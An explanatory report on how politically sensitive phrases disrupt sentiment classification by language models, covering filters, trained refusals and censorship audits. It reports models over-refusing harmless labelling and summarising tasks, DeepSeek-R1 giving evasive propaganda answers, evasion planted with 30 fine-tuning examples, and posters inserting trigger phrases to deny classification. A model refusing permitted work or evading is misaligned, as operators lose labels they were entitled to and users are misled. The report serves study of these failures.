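# How Politically Sensitive Text Disrupts Sentiment Classification by Language Models

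## How a sentiment pipeline works and where a sensitive phrase can break it

Sentiment classification means deciding whether a text expresses a positive, negative or neutral attitude. Retailers apply it to customer reviews, investors to posts about shares, and social scientists to news and public debate. It used to require a program trained on thousands of hand-labelled examples. A large language model, trained on an enormous body of text to continue whatever text it receives, can do it from a one-sentence instruction. Many organisations now send such models their texts in bulk and store the resulting labels.

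Language models also have restrictions that the older classifiers lacked. Their developers train them to decline some requests, and the companies that host them often add filters. Some of these restrictions concern politics, so a review that mentions a massacre or a banned movement may get no label, or a wrong one, even though the task is only to judge whether the customer liked the product. A *sensitive phrase* is a name, event or slogan that a provider's filter or a model's training treats as politically delicate. Which phrases count varies by provider.

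### The path of one review

A customer reviews a kettle: "Boils fast, but the lid snapped within a week and nobody answers my emails." Most readers would call this review negative. The retailer processes it with a *sentiment pipeline*, software that sends texts to a model one at a time, reads a label from each reply and counts the labels. Security engineers would call the review untrusted text because the retailer doesn't control what customers write.

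The software pastes the review into a prompt template, a fixed instruction to label the review's sentiment in one word, with a slot for the text. Alibaba Cloud documents this arrangement for running a model over a large table. The software fills the slot from each row, and each output row holds the model's full response and a field that indicates whether the run succeeded. The template usually also limits the answers. In the financial data behind FinLLM Leaderboard's *Benchmark DeepSeek on Financial Sentiment Analysis*, each entry pairs a short text with three permitted labels and the correct one. One post asks what is going on with a clothing company's shares and remarks that the numbers looked good. Its correct label is "neutral", which some readers would dispute, and a pipeline inherits such labeling conventions along with the data.

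An input filter may inspect the completed prompt before the model receives it. The model then writes a reply, which an output filter may also inspect. Code called a parser then searches the reply for one of the permitted words. The software stores the label it finds and computes an aggregate, such as the share of kettle reviews labeled negative. The manager who decides whether to withdraw the kettle probably sees only the aggregate.

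Some pipelines lack one or both filters. A company that runs an open-weight model (one whose parameters are public) on its own machines may have neither. If a company instead pays to use a model over the internet, it may be unable to turn the filters off.

### Safety training and guardrails

Safety training happens before anyone deploys the model. The developer further trains a model that can already produce fluent text, using sample conversations and ratings of its answers, until it favours some kinds of reply and declines certain requests. The model's parameters encode these tendencies, so every copy has them.

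A *guardrail*, such as Meta's Llama Guard, is a separate filter or model that judges whether an input or output is acceptable. *A bias towards neutrality?* (Rogers and Zhang, 2025) also describes the system prompt, a standing instruction that the operator places ahead of every exchange. Meta's recommended system prompt for Llama 2 included an instruction to keep responses "positive in nature", which could conflict with sentiment classification, where the correct label is sometimes "negative".

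Political restrictions can enter by any of these routes. In *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) distinguish filtered training text and fine-tuning from restrictive prompts and external guards. They use "censorship" only for refusals that suppress politically sensitive content, not for those that prevent harm, but concede that the two are hard to tell apart. Both leave the pipeline with the same missing label. For repair, the route matters more than the reason for the refusal, because changing hosts can remove an external filter but does not change the model's training.

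Safety training and guardrails both act on the instruction and the supplied text together. Chat interfaces let a developer put the two in separately marked messages, but the model still processes them as one sequence and has to infer which part is the instruction and which is the text to analyze. *SafeConstellations* (Maskey, Yadav and colleagues, 2025) writes the input as *x* ⊕ *t*, a text *x* wrapped in a task *t*, and gives an example of a model getting this wrong. Given a phrase about discouraging the hiring of disabled people, a Llama model replied that it could not design such a campaign, although it had been asked only for the phrase's sentiment. The paper calls this *task over-refusal*, meaning refusal of a harmless task because of what the supplied text contains. This definition depends on the intent of the task, so refusing to label even an ugly text is an error. The paper makes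 an exception for jailbreak prompts, which are texts written to get a model to ignore its restrictions.

An external filter has the same problem, often with less information. A keyword list matches a name wherever it occurs. A guard model uses more context, but Yadav and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models used for moderation confused mentioning an offensive term with using it, and so mislabelled posts that argued against hate speech.

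### One added phrase, five results

Suppose the kettle's owner adds that he bought it on the anniversary of a protest that one government does not want discussed. The lid is still broken and the emails are still unanswered, so the right label is still "negative". Five things can happen when the pipeline processes the revised review.

A filter may stop the request or the reply (a *block*). The pipeline usually receives a block as an error code, which the operator will see if the software logs errors. A block can also go unnoticed, because a blocked reply may arrive with a success code and an empty text field, according to the vendor CometAPI's guide *How to debug failed AI API generations*.

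The model itself may instead decline, which is called a *refusal*. Some services mark refusals explicitly, which is about the best an operator can hope for when a model refuses. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), a comparison of how models refuse harmful requests in English and Somali, used a Claude model to sort 800 responses. The service returned an explicit refusal marker for 34 of them, and the researchers passed those to a human.

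Often, though, the model returns a polite refusal in place of the label. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), models asked to edit social-media posts sometimes returned a refusal message instead. The researchers used a second model to find these messages because it worked better than a keyword search. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) show in *Refusal Is Not Scored* how easily a keyword search can miss refusals. They asked three small models what action to take in matters such as housing assistance for people described as American or North Korean, and searched the replies for wording such as "I can't". Twenty refusals, all on North Korean prompts, contained a curly apostrophe where the search used a straight one, so they were counted as ordinary answers. Correcting for the apostrophe raised the count from 71 refusals to 91, and the ratio of North Korean to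 American refusals from 1.15 to 1.76.

A *parse failure* is a reply that the software cannot read as one of the permitted labels. A model can complete the task and still cause one by adding a warning. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models on translating and summarising passages from Swiss criminal rulings. Google's Gemma 4 refused 0.2% of the translations but attached a disclaimer to 26.5%. A parser built to accept a single word may reject a whole reply because of a disclaimer that a clerk could skip. Models may add fewer warnings when the template demands one word, but the Swiss tests do not establish whether they do.

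A strict parser raises an error when the reply isn't a valid label. A lenient one that accepts a permitted word anywhere in the reply could find "negative" in a refusal to discuss negative portrayals of a government and store it as the label. Kashif and colleagues had a similar problem when one of their tools, a list of hateful words, flagged every refusal because the list contained "can" and the software had split "can't" in two.

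Another failure is the *label flip*, a change of label caused by an edit that should not change the sentiment. The model's reply is well formed and the database accepts it, so nothing alerts the operator. The closest evidence comes from Rogers and Zhang, who used GPT-3.5 to sort posts about the war in Ukraine from the Chinese platform Weibo into pro-Russian, pro-Ukrainian and neutral. Subject experts relabeled many of the "neutral" posts as pro-Russian. Four other models, given the same posts, also labeled most of them neutral.

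Rogers and Zhang suspect that safety training pushes models towards neutral labels, and the models with stronger safeguards did lean further that way. But the differences were small, and Falcon, which had freely completed offensive stereotypes in their earlier tests, gave neutral labels nearly as often as the rest. Some of the expert labels are also debatable. For example, the experts changed the label to pro-Russian on an item reporting that Hungary refuses to support sanctions on Russian nuclear energy. The study concerns stance rather than sentiment, and the models are old. Although it offers only weak evidence about the cause, it is decent evidence that doubtful "neutral" labels can accumulate on political text without any error message.

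Finally, the model may correctly answer "negative". This may well be the most common result, and some models handle other sensitive material without trouble. In the Swiss tests, Alibaba's Qwen3 neither refused nor added a warning. But one good run is weak evidence, because the same review may fail on one run and succeed on another. Wuhrmann and colleagues sent each prompt three times and attributed 27% of the variation in outcomes to chance in how the model samples its words.

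A failure's effect on the aggregate depends on what the software stores in place of the label. For example, if 400 of 1,000 reviews are negative and 50 of those contain the phrase and fail, dropping them lowers the negative share from 40% to 36.8%, while recording them as neutral lowers it to 35%. The error would be smaller if failures were random, but there is little reason to expect that. In a companion test, Kashif and colleagues asked models how they would feel about various social situations. Llama 3.1 refused 43 of 60 North Korean prompts and 20 of 60 American ones, so discarding the refusals removed far more of the North Korean prompts.

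### When a changed label is an error

Some phrases ought to change the label. If the customer writes that he will never buy from the firm again because it supports a certain party, the review has become more hostile and the model should register that. A slogan can be praise in one mouth and sarcasm in another. A changed label therefore counts as a flip only if the edit was neutral, meaning that careful human readers would give both versions the same label. (Blocks, refusals and parse failures need no such condition. The operator asked for a label and did not get one.)

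The security company CrowdStrike applied this reasoning to computer code in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). It added phrases to a model's instructions that were irrelevant to the programming task, so an unbiased model should have written equally secure code with and without them. Sentiment is harder to hold constant, because almost any added words can carry some feeling. A sensible control is to replace the sensitive phrase with one of the same length and tone that no provider is likely to treat as sensitive.

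### Accidental and deliberate triggers

Most sensitive phrases presumably enter a pipeline by accident, because the news often covers massacres, coups and banned parties. *Experiments In Meme Tracking*, an undated post from the GDELT Project, which analyses world news, gives an early account from an operator. Bison, an early Google model, answered a question about bias in one article on women's dress in Saudi Arabia, then refused the same question about another article on the subject. GDELT thought providers had designed their guardrails to stop home users from tricking a model into writing something offensive. A news organisation, by contrast, wants to summarise or classify texts it did not write and cannot choose.

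The same complaint applies to newer models. In *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (2026), researchers asked models to assign themes to interviews with survivors of firearm violence, and the models refused 44% of the requests on average. In some refusals, the model said it would not discuss content that glorifies violence, even though the content was a victim's account. Violence rather than politics triggered these refusals, but the mechanism is the same accidental one, and the analysis lost much of what the survivors had said.

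Someone posting on a platform that a company monitors for public mood could deliberately add a trigger phrase in the hope that the company's model will refuse to classify the post. Security researchers call this *denial of service*, an attack that stops a system from doing its work. The attacker needs no access to the pipeline beyond the ability to post. Yadav and colleagues provide some indirect support for this idea, as they found that text intended to manipulate models into dropping their restrictions sometimes increased refusals on political prompts instead.

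The log entries for deliberate and accidental triggers may be identical, but the pattern of lost texts could differ. Accidental losses will tend to follow the news, whereas an author who triggers failures on purpose chooses which texts disappear and can repeat whatever works.

### The direct evidence

The obvious experiment is an *insertion test*, which runs the same text with and without a sensitive phrase and compares the results. As of October 2026, no published study appears to have used this test to compare how political phrases affect sentiment labelling across current models. Existing work covers parts of the problem.

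Maskey and colleagues tested Claude, GPT-4o, Qwen and Llama models on 1,047 items, including 252 requests for sentiment classification, the task this report covers. But the sensitive texts are mostly harmful instructions and jailbreak prompts, and politics appears only in passing.

CrowdStrike tested how politically sensitive phrases affect code written by the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. The model produced code with vulnerabilities in 19% of cases without any added phrase, and in 27.2% when its instructions said that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. It refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded model with no outside filter, so the effect came from the model itself. However, the task was programming, and the phrase was in the system prompt, which the operator writes in a sentiment pipeline,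 not the customer. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, suspected the report of picking out the worst results. That seems a fair worry about the size of the effect, since CrowdStrike tried 121 combinations of phrases and the largest effect among so many will tend to overstate the typical one.

Other studies ask models political questions directly. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) paired 32 prompts on subjects sensitive in China with Western parallels and used refusal data from 20 models. Yadav and colleagues built 3,600 political prompts for seven models. The refusal rates in these studies do not apply to a sentiment pipeline, because a model that declines to explain a massacre might still label a kettle review that mentions one, and a keyword filter might block both the question and the review.

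## Blocks imposed by the service around the model

Blocks come from the filters around a hosted model. Chinese companies have a particular reason to use these filters because Chinese rules on generative AI forbid content that harms national security or breaks other content laws. A model's trained refusals vary from one run to the next, so they are an unreliable way to comply. Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance had also filtered text by keyword for years before they offered chatbots.

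In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) looked for these filters in five chat services: DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi, ByteDance's Doubao and Baidu-Chat. With three experts on Chinese information controls, they compiled 80 queries likely to trigger censorship and wrote each in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese. Between 9 and 16 March 2025, they sent all 240 versions to every service five times, about 6,000 chats in total.

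A program opened each chat site in a browser, started a new conversation for every query and typed it in with human-like pauses. The researchers also intercepted and decrypted the traffic between the browser and the service, because the screen can be misleading. When DeepSeek's filter stopped a query, for example, the traffic contained an explicit content-filter marker, but the site displayed no warning, and a user could not have distinguished the block from a refusal by the model.

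### Where the five services blocked

Baidu-Chat blocked 186 of the 240 query versions at least once, Kimi 117, DeepSeek 88, Qwen 62 and Doubao 14. Baidu-Chat therefore blocked about thirteen times as many as Doubao, though both providers are under the same law. The researchers chose the queries to provoke censorship, so these figures don't measure how often a service would block ordinary reviews.

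All five services had filters on both the input and the output. If DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi or Doubao blocked a query at input once, it blocked that query on all five runs. Qwen, for instance, blocked 33 query versions 165 times. Baidu-Chat blocked only one query at input, but it stopped others just before searching the web, with much the same effect.

Output blocking was far less consistent. In 349 cases, a service blocked the answer to a query at least once, but it blocked the answer on every run in only 29 of them. The model words its answer differently each time, and the filter reacts to the wording. DeepSeek's filter usually blocked answers to a question about who leads China because they contained Xi Jinping's name.

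A sentiment pipeline should have more trouble with input filters than with output filters. If the template asks for a single word, a reply such as "negative" is unlikely to trigger an output filter. But some operators also ask the model to explain its label or quote the passage that decided it. Those replies may repeat the sensitive phrase and trigger the output filter, even if the input filter let the original text through.

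Three services also blocked answers after a web search returned results, and Kimi did so 121 times. DeepSeek's filter stopped 73.5% of answers when it searched the web, compared with 11.7% when it didn't. The search results may have introduced forbidden names, but DeepSeek also decides when to search and may do so mainly for more sensitive questions, which could explain some of the difference. Classifying the sentiment of a review doesn't require a web search, so an operator can avoid this risk by leaving search off.

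Ablove and colleagues found that every query blocked at input, or just before a search, contained at least one keyword combination that triggered the filter by itself. A customer who used the same words in the kettle review while complaining about the lid would probably trigger it too. But the researchers tested only questions, and the surrounding text of a long review could conceivably change the result.

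Qwen, DeepSeek and Doubao each blocked the same queries at input in both Chinese scripts but a largely different set in English. For example, Qwen blocked two of the three questions about disputed sovereignty in English but usually answered them in full in Chinese. Some operators translate foreign reviews before labelling them. These results suggest that translation could cause a review to be blocked when the original would have been accepted, or the reverse.

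### Chat sites and developer interfaces

Ablove and colleagues measured consumer chat sites, whereas a pipeline sends its texts through a developer interface (API). A company can filter the two differently, even when both use the same model.

In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this by sending 100 sensitive statements to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5 through both their chat sites and their APIs. According to Lantern, an online collection of research findings, the chat sites were stricter. GPT-4o, used as the judge, classified 18% of chat-site replies as moderated, compared with 9% from Gemini's API and 13% from OpenAI's. For statements about political ideology, Gemini's chat site moderated twice as often as its API.

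The direction of this result is more believable than its size, because the ratio for ChatGPT rose from 1.4 to 15.6 when Claude judged the replies instead. The 100 statements covered five categories, so the political ratio probably rests on few examples. In one category, miscellaneous offensive topics, Gemini's API was stricter than its chat site. Still, figures from a chat site probably overstate the blocking that a pipeline would encounter through Google's or OpenAI's API.

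Alibaba's case is clearer because its developer documentation describes the filter. Qwen Cloud, which offers access to Alibaba's Qwen models, automatically moderates every API request. It screens the text of system messages, prompts, conversation history and generated replies. Its error code for blocked content, *data_inspection_failed*, is the one that Ablove and colleagues found in traffic from the Qwen chat site. This suggests that the API and the chat site share a filtering system, though they could still use different word lists.

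There is less evidence about DeepSeek's API. *There Is No War in Ba Sing Se* (2026), a comparison of content moderation across models, languages and places, found that DeepSeek's rate of "soft moderation" was 15.2% higher, in relative terms, on a local copy than through the API. One would expect an added filter to have the opposite effect. But soft moderation differs from a request that ends in an error, so the figure is weak evidence about blocks.

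Using a Chinese service from abroad does not avoid its filters. Ablove and colleagues reached the chat sites from the United States, and in February 2025 they also ran tests from Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan. DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and Doubao blocked the same queries at input in all three places. However, *There Is No War in Ba Sing Se* found differences between locations in its wider set of models, which were largest for political content. A company that moves its servers to a new region should therefore repeat its tests.

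All five chat services changed during 2025, and their makers have since released newer models, so the March 2025 counts are a poor basis for choosing a provider today.

### How a block reaches the software

Every web request returns a three-digit status code. 200 means the server accepted the request, and 400 means it rejected the request as faulty. Many programs check this code and little else, which detects only some blocks.

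DeepSeek's and Kimi's chat sites stream answers as the model writes them. The service has to send an HTTP 200 status code before any of the answer, so it cannot use the status code to report a block. Instead, it sends a content-filter marker inside a response that appears successful. Qwen's site rejects a blocked query before opening the connection, so it can return an HTTP 400 error. The table combines what Ablove and colleagues recorded on the chat sites with Qwen Cloud's developer documentation.

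| Service | Block at input | Block during the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, API | Code 400, *data_inspection_failed*, usually with a message about input data | Code 400, *data_inspection_failed*, usually with a message about output data |
| Qwen, chat site | Code 400, inspection error marked "input" | Partial text, then an inspection error marked "output" |
| DeepSeek, chat site | Code 200, then a content-filter marker and no answer | Partial text, then a content-filter marker |
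| Kimi, chat site | Code 200, then a content-filter marker and no answer | Partial text, then a content-filter marker |
| Doubao, chat site | An apology in place of the answer, and a pop-up notice | Partial text, then an apology and a pop-up notice |
| Baidu-Chat, chat site | A pop-up notice suggesting another subject | Full text in the traffic, mostly hidden on screen |

Doubao's behaviour would cause the most trouble in a pipeline because its apology arrives as ordinary text, and a program without access to the pop-up notice would treat it as the model's answer. A filter that interrupts a reply can also cause errors if the template asks for reasons first and the label last, because it cuts off the label and a lenient parser may misread the remaining reasoning.

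A 400 status code is easier to notice but still ambiguous. Alibaba Cloud uses it for dozens of unrelated faults, including malformed requests, texts that exceed the model's length limit and unpaid bills, so an operator who logs only the status code cannot tell a blocked review from an overdue account. The named error code is more useful, and the accompanying message often indicates whether the filter acted on the input or the output, although one variant, "Input or output data may contain inappropriate content", does not.

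When a text is blocked, Alibaba Cloud recommends changing the input and trying again, or asking an account manager for an exemption. Someone writing a prompt can reword it, but a retailer that removes the offending words from a customer's review may also remove part of the opinion.

Resending a blocked review is unlikely to help either. Alibaba Cloud recommends a limited number of automatic retries for overload and temporary faults. The input filters on the chat sites are consistent, so a pipeline that retried blocked reviews in the same way would probably get the same error until it reached the limit.

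Qwen Cloud tells developers to catch moderation errors and not to show the raw message to users. This is reasonable for a chatbot, but in a pipeline, code that catches the error and moves on to the next review can erase the only sign that a label is missing. The provider's records may not show which calls failed, because Alibaba Cloud keeps call logs for some models in three regions only after the customer enables them, and it cannot recover earlier calls.

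Programmers who use several providers often rely on a library that translates every service's responses into one format. If the library mistranslates the finish reason, the field that indicates why a reply ended, a pipeline can treat a filtered reply as a complete one. CodSpeed's *fix: map Zhipu GLM non-standard finish_reason values* records a 2026 correction to one such library, LiteLLM. The Chinese company Zhipu used finish reasons for its GLM models that LiteLLM had not been mapping to the standard values.

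When a company analyses the sentiment of recorded calls, it first converts them to text, and this step can remove words without returning an error. Fun-ASR, a speech recognition model on Qwen Cloud, filters transcripts against a list of sensitive words by default, and can replace matches with asterisks or delete them. Qwen Cloud's guide does not include the list, but its separate rules for voice recordings name politics, pornography and violence as sensitive subjects. If the list includes political terms, the sentiment model may receive a sentence with its subject missing and still return a valid label.

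Some providers' filters target subjects other than politics. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API safety filters* describes classifiers that monitor inputs and outputs for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic acknowledges that they sometimes block legitimate requests. There is no obvious reason why such a filter would block a review that mentions a banned party. It seems more likely to block a news report about a nerve-agent attack, and an operator could easily mistake that block for a political one.

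### Operators' accounts

The GDELT Project's post, cited earlier, gives more detail about its trouble with Google's Bison model. The post is undated, but one of ChatGPT's answers in it gives a knowledge cutoff of September 2021, which suggests the post is from 2023. GDELT gave Bison an article about violence between residents and African migrants in the Tunisian city of Sfax and asked whether it contained bias, whether it discussed racial, ethnic or religious conflict, and which keywords described it. Bison returned nothing for any of the three requests. ChatGPT handled all three, and Claude answered the questions about bias and conflict.

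Three different tasks failed on the same article, so the article probably set off the guardrail more than the instruction did. It's harder to tell whether politics was a factor, because the article quoted people who called the migrants "hordes" and gangsters, and a hate-speech filter could have reacted to those words.

The models that did answer were not necessarily reliable. GDELT asked ChatGPT four times whether one article on Saudi dress rules was biased. ChatGPT reported no clear bias the first and third times, but listed several kinds the second time. A company that switches providers to avoid a filter may therefore get inconsistent labels instead of missing ones.

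Other GDELT posts describe larger losses. *How LLM Guardrails Often Prove Fatal To Breaking & Major Story News Analysis* reports that major commercial models at first would not summarise any coverage of events in Gaza. *Gemini 1.5 Pro's 1 Million Token Model Summarizing An Evening News Broadcast* describes a filter that repeatedly cut off summaries of a television news programme, though GPT-4 could summarise the same programme.

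These are failure reports from one organisation with unusually difficult material, and the models are obsolete. They show that guardrails have interrupted ordinary news analysis outside China, but they can't be used to estimate how often current services do this.

A newer case is closer to sentiment labelling because the model was asked to judge supplied text. Lipphardt and colleagues tried to use Gemini 2.5 Flash, through its API, to judge whether replies in their study had been moderated. According to Lantern, Gemini blocked every attempt and cited safety, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o completed the whole task. The model's output would have been harmless. The statements covered sexuality, religion and hate speech as well as politics, so political content may not have caused the blocks.

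### What a block leaves unknown

A block is good evidence that a filter was triggered, but it seldom shows which words triggered it. Alibaba's standard error message contains neither the offending phrase nor its category, so a review that mentions a banned movement and also contains a string of obscenities produces the same code whichever one triggered the block. Qwen Cloud has separate codes for suspected copyright infringement and for rules set up by the customer, so an operator can at least rule out those causes.

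Sometimes an operator can't be sure that a filter was involved. Xinyu He (2026) described such a case in *GPT 5.4 in the deployment always responded with "I'm sorry"*, posted on a Microsoft forum on 2 April 2026. A GPT-5.4 deployment on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, had begun to answer every message, even "hi", with the same one-line apology. The team had changed neither the code nor the system prompt, and Xinyu He asked whether content filtering was the cause. Nothing in the exchange was political. If the same fault had begun in a news pipeline on the day of a banned anniversary, the operator might well have blamed news about the anniversary.

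Running the same text several times can help show what blocked it. In the traffic study, input blocks recurred on all five runs. When a model itself refused a query at least once, it did so in three of the five runs on average. A text that fails every time is therefore more likely to have been blocked by an input filter, and one that fails only sometimes is more likely to have been blocked by an output filter or refused by the model because of its training. This evidence is weaker when an operator sets the model to give the same answer each time, because its refusals will then recur as well.

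Apple's software for developers distinguishes more directly between guardrail errors and refusals by the model. In *Model w/ Guardrails Disabled Still Frequently Refuses to Summarize Text*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, an Apple engineer explains that apps should handle both. The developer who started the thread had disabled the guardrails, but the model still often refused to summarise current news.

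## Refusals and evasions trained into the model

A model can refuse or evade a political question even when no filter is involved. Auditors look for this behaviour by downloading a model's weights (its parameters) and running them on machines they control. Any refusal that remains comes from the model itself. If the developer's own service refuses more often, the difference suggests a filter, a hidden system prompt or a different version of the model.

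Whether a model refuses can depend on how it is accessed. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) put 10,030 questions on subjects sensitive in China to a downloaded copy of Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B, which clearly refused only 13. They found the same model much stricter on Alibaba's chat site but give no count. An easier test is to access the same model through another service. In *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026), Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 refused 20 questions about company reports through its native service but answered all 20 through a proxy.

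Outsiders cannot download closed models such as GPT or Claude, so auditors have to infer from the form of a refusal whether it came from training or from an outside filter. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes error messages, canned refusals (identical text in reply to many different prompts) and generated refusals, which the model words differently each time. It attributes errors and canned text to outside filters, and generated refusals to training. This method can misclassify a refusal that the model has memorised. Downloaded copies of DeepSeek-R1, for example, sometimes decline with a fixed sentence about being a "helpful and harmless" assistant, which the method could count as canned and wrongly attribute to a filter.

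### How DeepSeek-R1 evades questions

Naseh and colleagues wanted questions that R1 would not answer but other models would. They drew up 96 sensitive categories using the news organisation China Digital Times' archive of 1,965 articles deleted from the Chinese internet. GPT-4o wrote 1,164 candidate questions, and many more came from Twitter and Reddit. The researchers dropped any question that at least one of three American models flagged as unsafe, asked R1 the rest, and kept only those it refused or evaded. R1's failure rate on the final 10,030 questions is therefore 100% by construction and can't be used to estimate how often it fails on political questions in general.

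The set is more useful for showing how R1 fails. R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but on these questions it left the reasoning empty. It gave a stock answer favourable to China in 97.3% of cases and declined outright in 2.7%. For example, when asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, it replied that Taiwan had belonged to China since ancient times and that reunification would surely come. A program that searches for phrases such as "I cannot" would miss nearly all of these failures.

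In a second test, the researchers used GPT-4.1 to write 30 new questions for each category and did not discard the ones R1 answered. R1 failed on all 30 in 66 categories and on more than 90% in another 20. Even on the Great Leap Forward, one of the categories where it failed least often, it failed on two-thirds. This test is better evidence that the behaviour is widespread, although all the questions were about subjects chosen for their sensitivity.

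DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training, failed much less often than R1 on the original 10,030 questions. It gave stock answers to 12.92% and refused 0.48%. Naseh and colleagues ran V3 on Microsoft's Azure, which should rule out DeepSeek's own filter but not one of Microsoft's. The comparison exaggerates the gap between the models because the researchers selected questions that R1 had failed. R1 failed on 99.57% of the questions in Chinese, 81.34% in Korean and 61.16% in Farsi. Its 100% failure rate in English was guaranteed because the questions were chosen from its English failures.

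DeepSeek also released six smaller models trained on R1's outputs, a process called distillation. These failed on at most 0.30% of the questions, so evasion doesn't automatically pass from one model to another. However, when Naseh and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on about 1,000 ordinary examples and only 30 evasive answers about Taiwan, it evaded 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. Some of the evasion spread to other sensitive subjects, while scores on mathematics and science tests barely changed. An operator who downloads a model that someone else has retrained therefore cannot rely on its benchmark scores to detect evasion.

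### Why another audit found so few refusals

Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, also tested R1 on subjects from China Digital Times. In February and March 2025, they used DeepSeek's official API to ask R1, in Chinese, to comment on 646 sensitive topics. But their headline figure was low, with 12 topics (1.9%) producing no answer. The API rejected four with an error and returned empty text for the other eight.

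The researchers then compared each answer with the reasoning R1 wrote before it. In 72 cases, about 11%, the reasoning contained words from the topic but the answer contained none. Many of these topics involved criticism of the government or calls for collective action. There were no such cases among 20 ordinary topics, such as global warming. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because a sample of 20 would contain no such cases about one time in ten even if the true rate for ordinary topics were also 11%.

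To find out what R1 had left out, researchers gave its reasoning to DeepSeek-V3 as a new prompt and treated V3's reply as the answer R1 should have given. R1's answers more often lacked words such as "government", "data" and "transparency". But the answers also lacked "suggestion", "improve" and "comment", which V3 might well have used if it took the reasoning for a draft to review. This makes the missing words hard to interpret as censorship.

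Much of the difference between the two audits comes from how the researchers chose their prompts. Naseh and colleagues discarded questions that R1 answered, whereas Qiu and colleagues kept every topic, including technology and rural affairs, which caused no failures. The audits also counted failures differently. R1's stock answer about Taiwan is a failure in Naseh and colleagues' audit, but it would pass Qiu and colleagues' keyword test because it repeats the word "Taiwan".

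This doesn't explain everything. In the second audit, R1 wrote relevant reasoning for every topic that received an answer, while in the first it usually skipped the reasoning, even in Chinese. The request to "comment on this social issue" may have prompted it to reason, or DeepSeek's API may have served a different version of the model. Qiu and colleagues wrongly suggest that the first audit found more censorship because it used distilled models. The first audit's main results came from the full R1, and the distilled models hardly failed.

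### Models from other countries

Yadav and colleagues found high refusal rates among American models. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B refused 63% of the prompts and GPT-4o 37%, compared with 39% for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Half of the prompts came from tweets that Twitter had removed or withheld, and half from a public collection of prompts on Chinese politics, which they adapted to six countries. They also had a model rewrite the prompts to make the sensitive issue explicit.

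Many of those refusals may have had little to do with politics. Naseh and colleagues examined what appears to be the same public collection and found that OpenAI's o3-mini-high refused about 83% of the prompts, largely because they were harmful. Yadav and colleagues tried to remove this problem by extracting the topics from each prompt, asking only whether the model could answer questions about them, and counting a refusal as censorship. With this question, GPT-4o's refusal rate fell to 7% and Qwen's to 5%.

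Llama 3.1 8B still had the highest refusal rate, at 27%, but that figure excludes the 87% of its replies that were irrelevant or nonsensical. Complete refusals made up only 3.5% of all its replies. The 12% the researchers report for "DeepSeek R1" is also misleading, because they tested a Llama model distilled from R1. The same distilled model failed on just 0.15% of the questions in *R1dacted*.

Noels and colleagues used much milder prompts. They asked 14 models to "Tell me about" 2,371 political figures, in up to six languages, and collected 156,486 replies. Only 3.3% were refusals, but the rate varied widely between models. The Russian models YandexGPT and GigaChat refused very often in Russian, frequently with canned text. Among Western models, Gemini with Google's default filters had the highest refusal rate, and it refused most often when asked about people from the United States and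 other developed countries. The filter probably explains most of the difference between this Gemini and the less filtered one, though the researchers used a different Gemini version for each setting.

Mistral's French model ranked next for refusals among the Western models, and it generated those refusals itself. Some of them may be harmless, because the researchers also counted replies stating that the model had no information about a minor politician, and such replies may be accurate.

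They also looked for "soft censorship", which they defined as leaving out an accusation or a point of praise that at least 80% of the models mentioned. Anthropic's Claude, Baidu's Wenxiaoyan and YandexGPT tended to omit the most. These models also wrote shorter answers, so some omissions may reflect brevity. Still, counting only refusals can miss omissions like those of Wenxiaoyan, which seldom refused questions about Chinese figures but often left out such details.

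A model can also pick up evasions from its training text without anyone intending it. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt) compared popular models' answers to identical questions written in Simplified characters, used in mainland China, and Traditional characters, used in Taiwan and Hong Kong. When asked about the Uyghurs in Simplified characters, ChatGPT mentioned "tense relations" with Han Chinese, but it described camps and genocide when asked in Traditional characters. The paper found some bias of this kind in every model tested.

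An experiment published in *Nature* and described in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* (Osmonbekov, 2026) supports this explanation. Researchers further trained Meta's Llama 2 on 6,400 news items scripted by the Chinese state. The retrained model gave the more pro-Beijing answer nearly 80% of the time. A model with this bias might label criticism of a government more harshly than it should, though neither study tested sentiment labels.

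### Audits published in 2026

Studies published this year still find that Chinese models refuse more often than Western ones, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the request. In *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China*, Pan and Xu tested models on 145 political questions they had compiled in June 2023. Chinese models refused between 30% and 60% of them and Western models no more than 3%, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*. Pan and Xu found smaller differences on less sensitive questions.

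*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6, on 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as a petition. The requests set the same activity in China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. Four Chinese models refused 86% of the requests set in China and 24% of those set abroad. Four American models refused 23% of the requests set in China and none of those set abroad.

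The American result suggests that Chinese developers' models are not the only ones that restrict this material. The American models may have learned that protest is dangerous in China and become cautious about helping with it, but the study cannot establish the cause. It also cannot separate the effects of training from those of filters, because Liu and colleagues used hosted services for most models and counted blocks as refusals.

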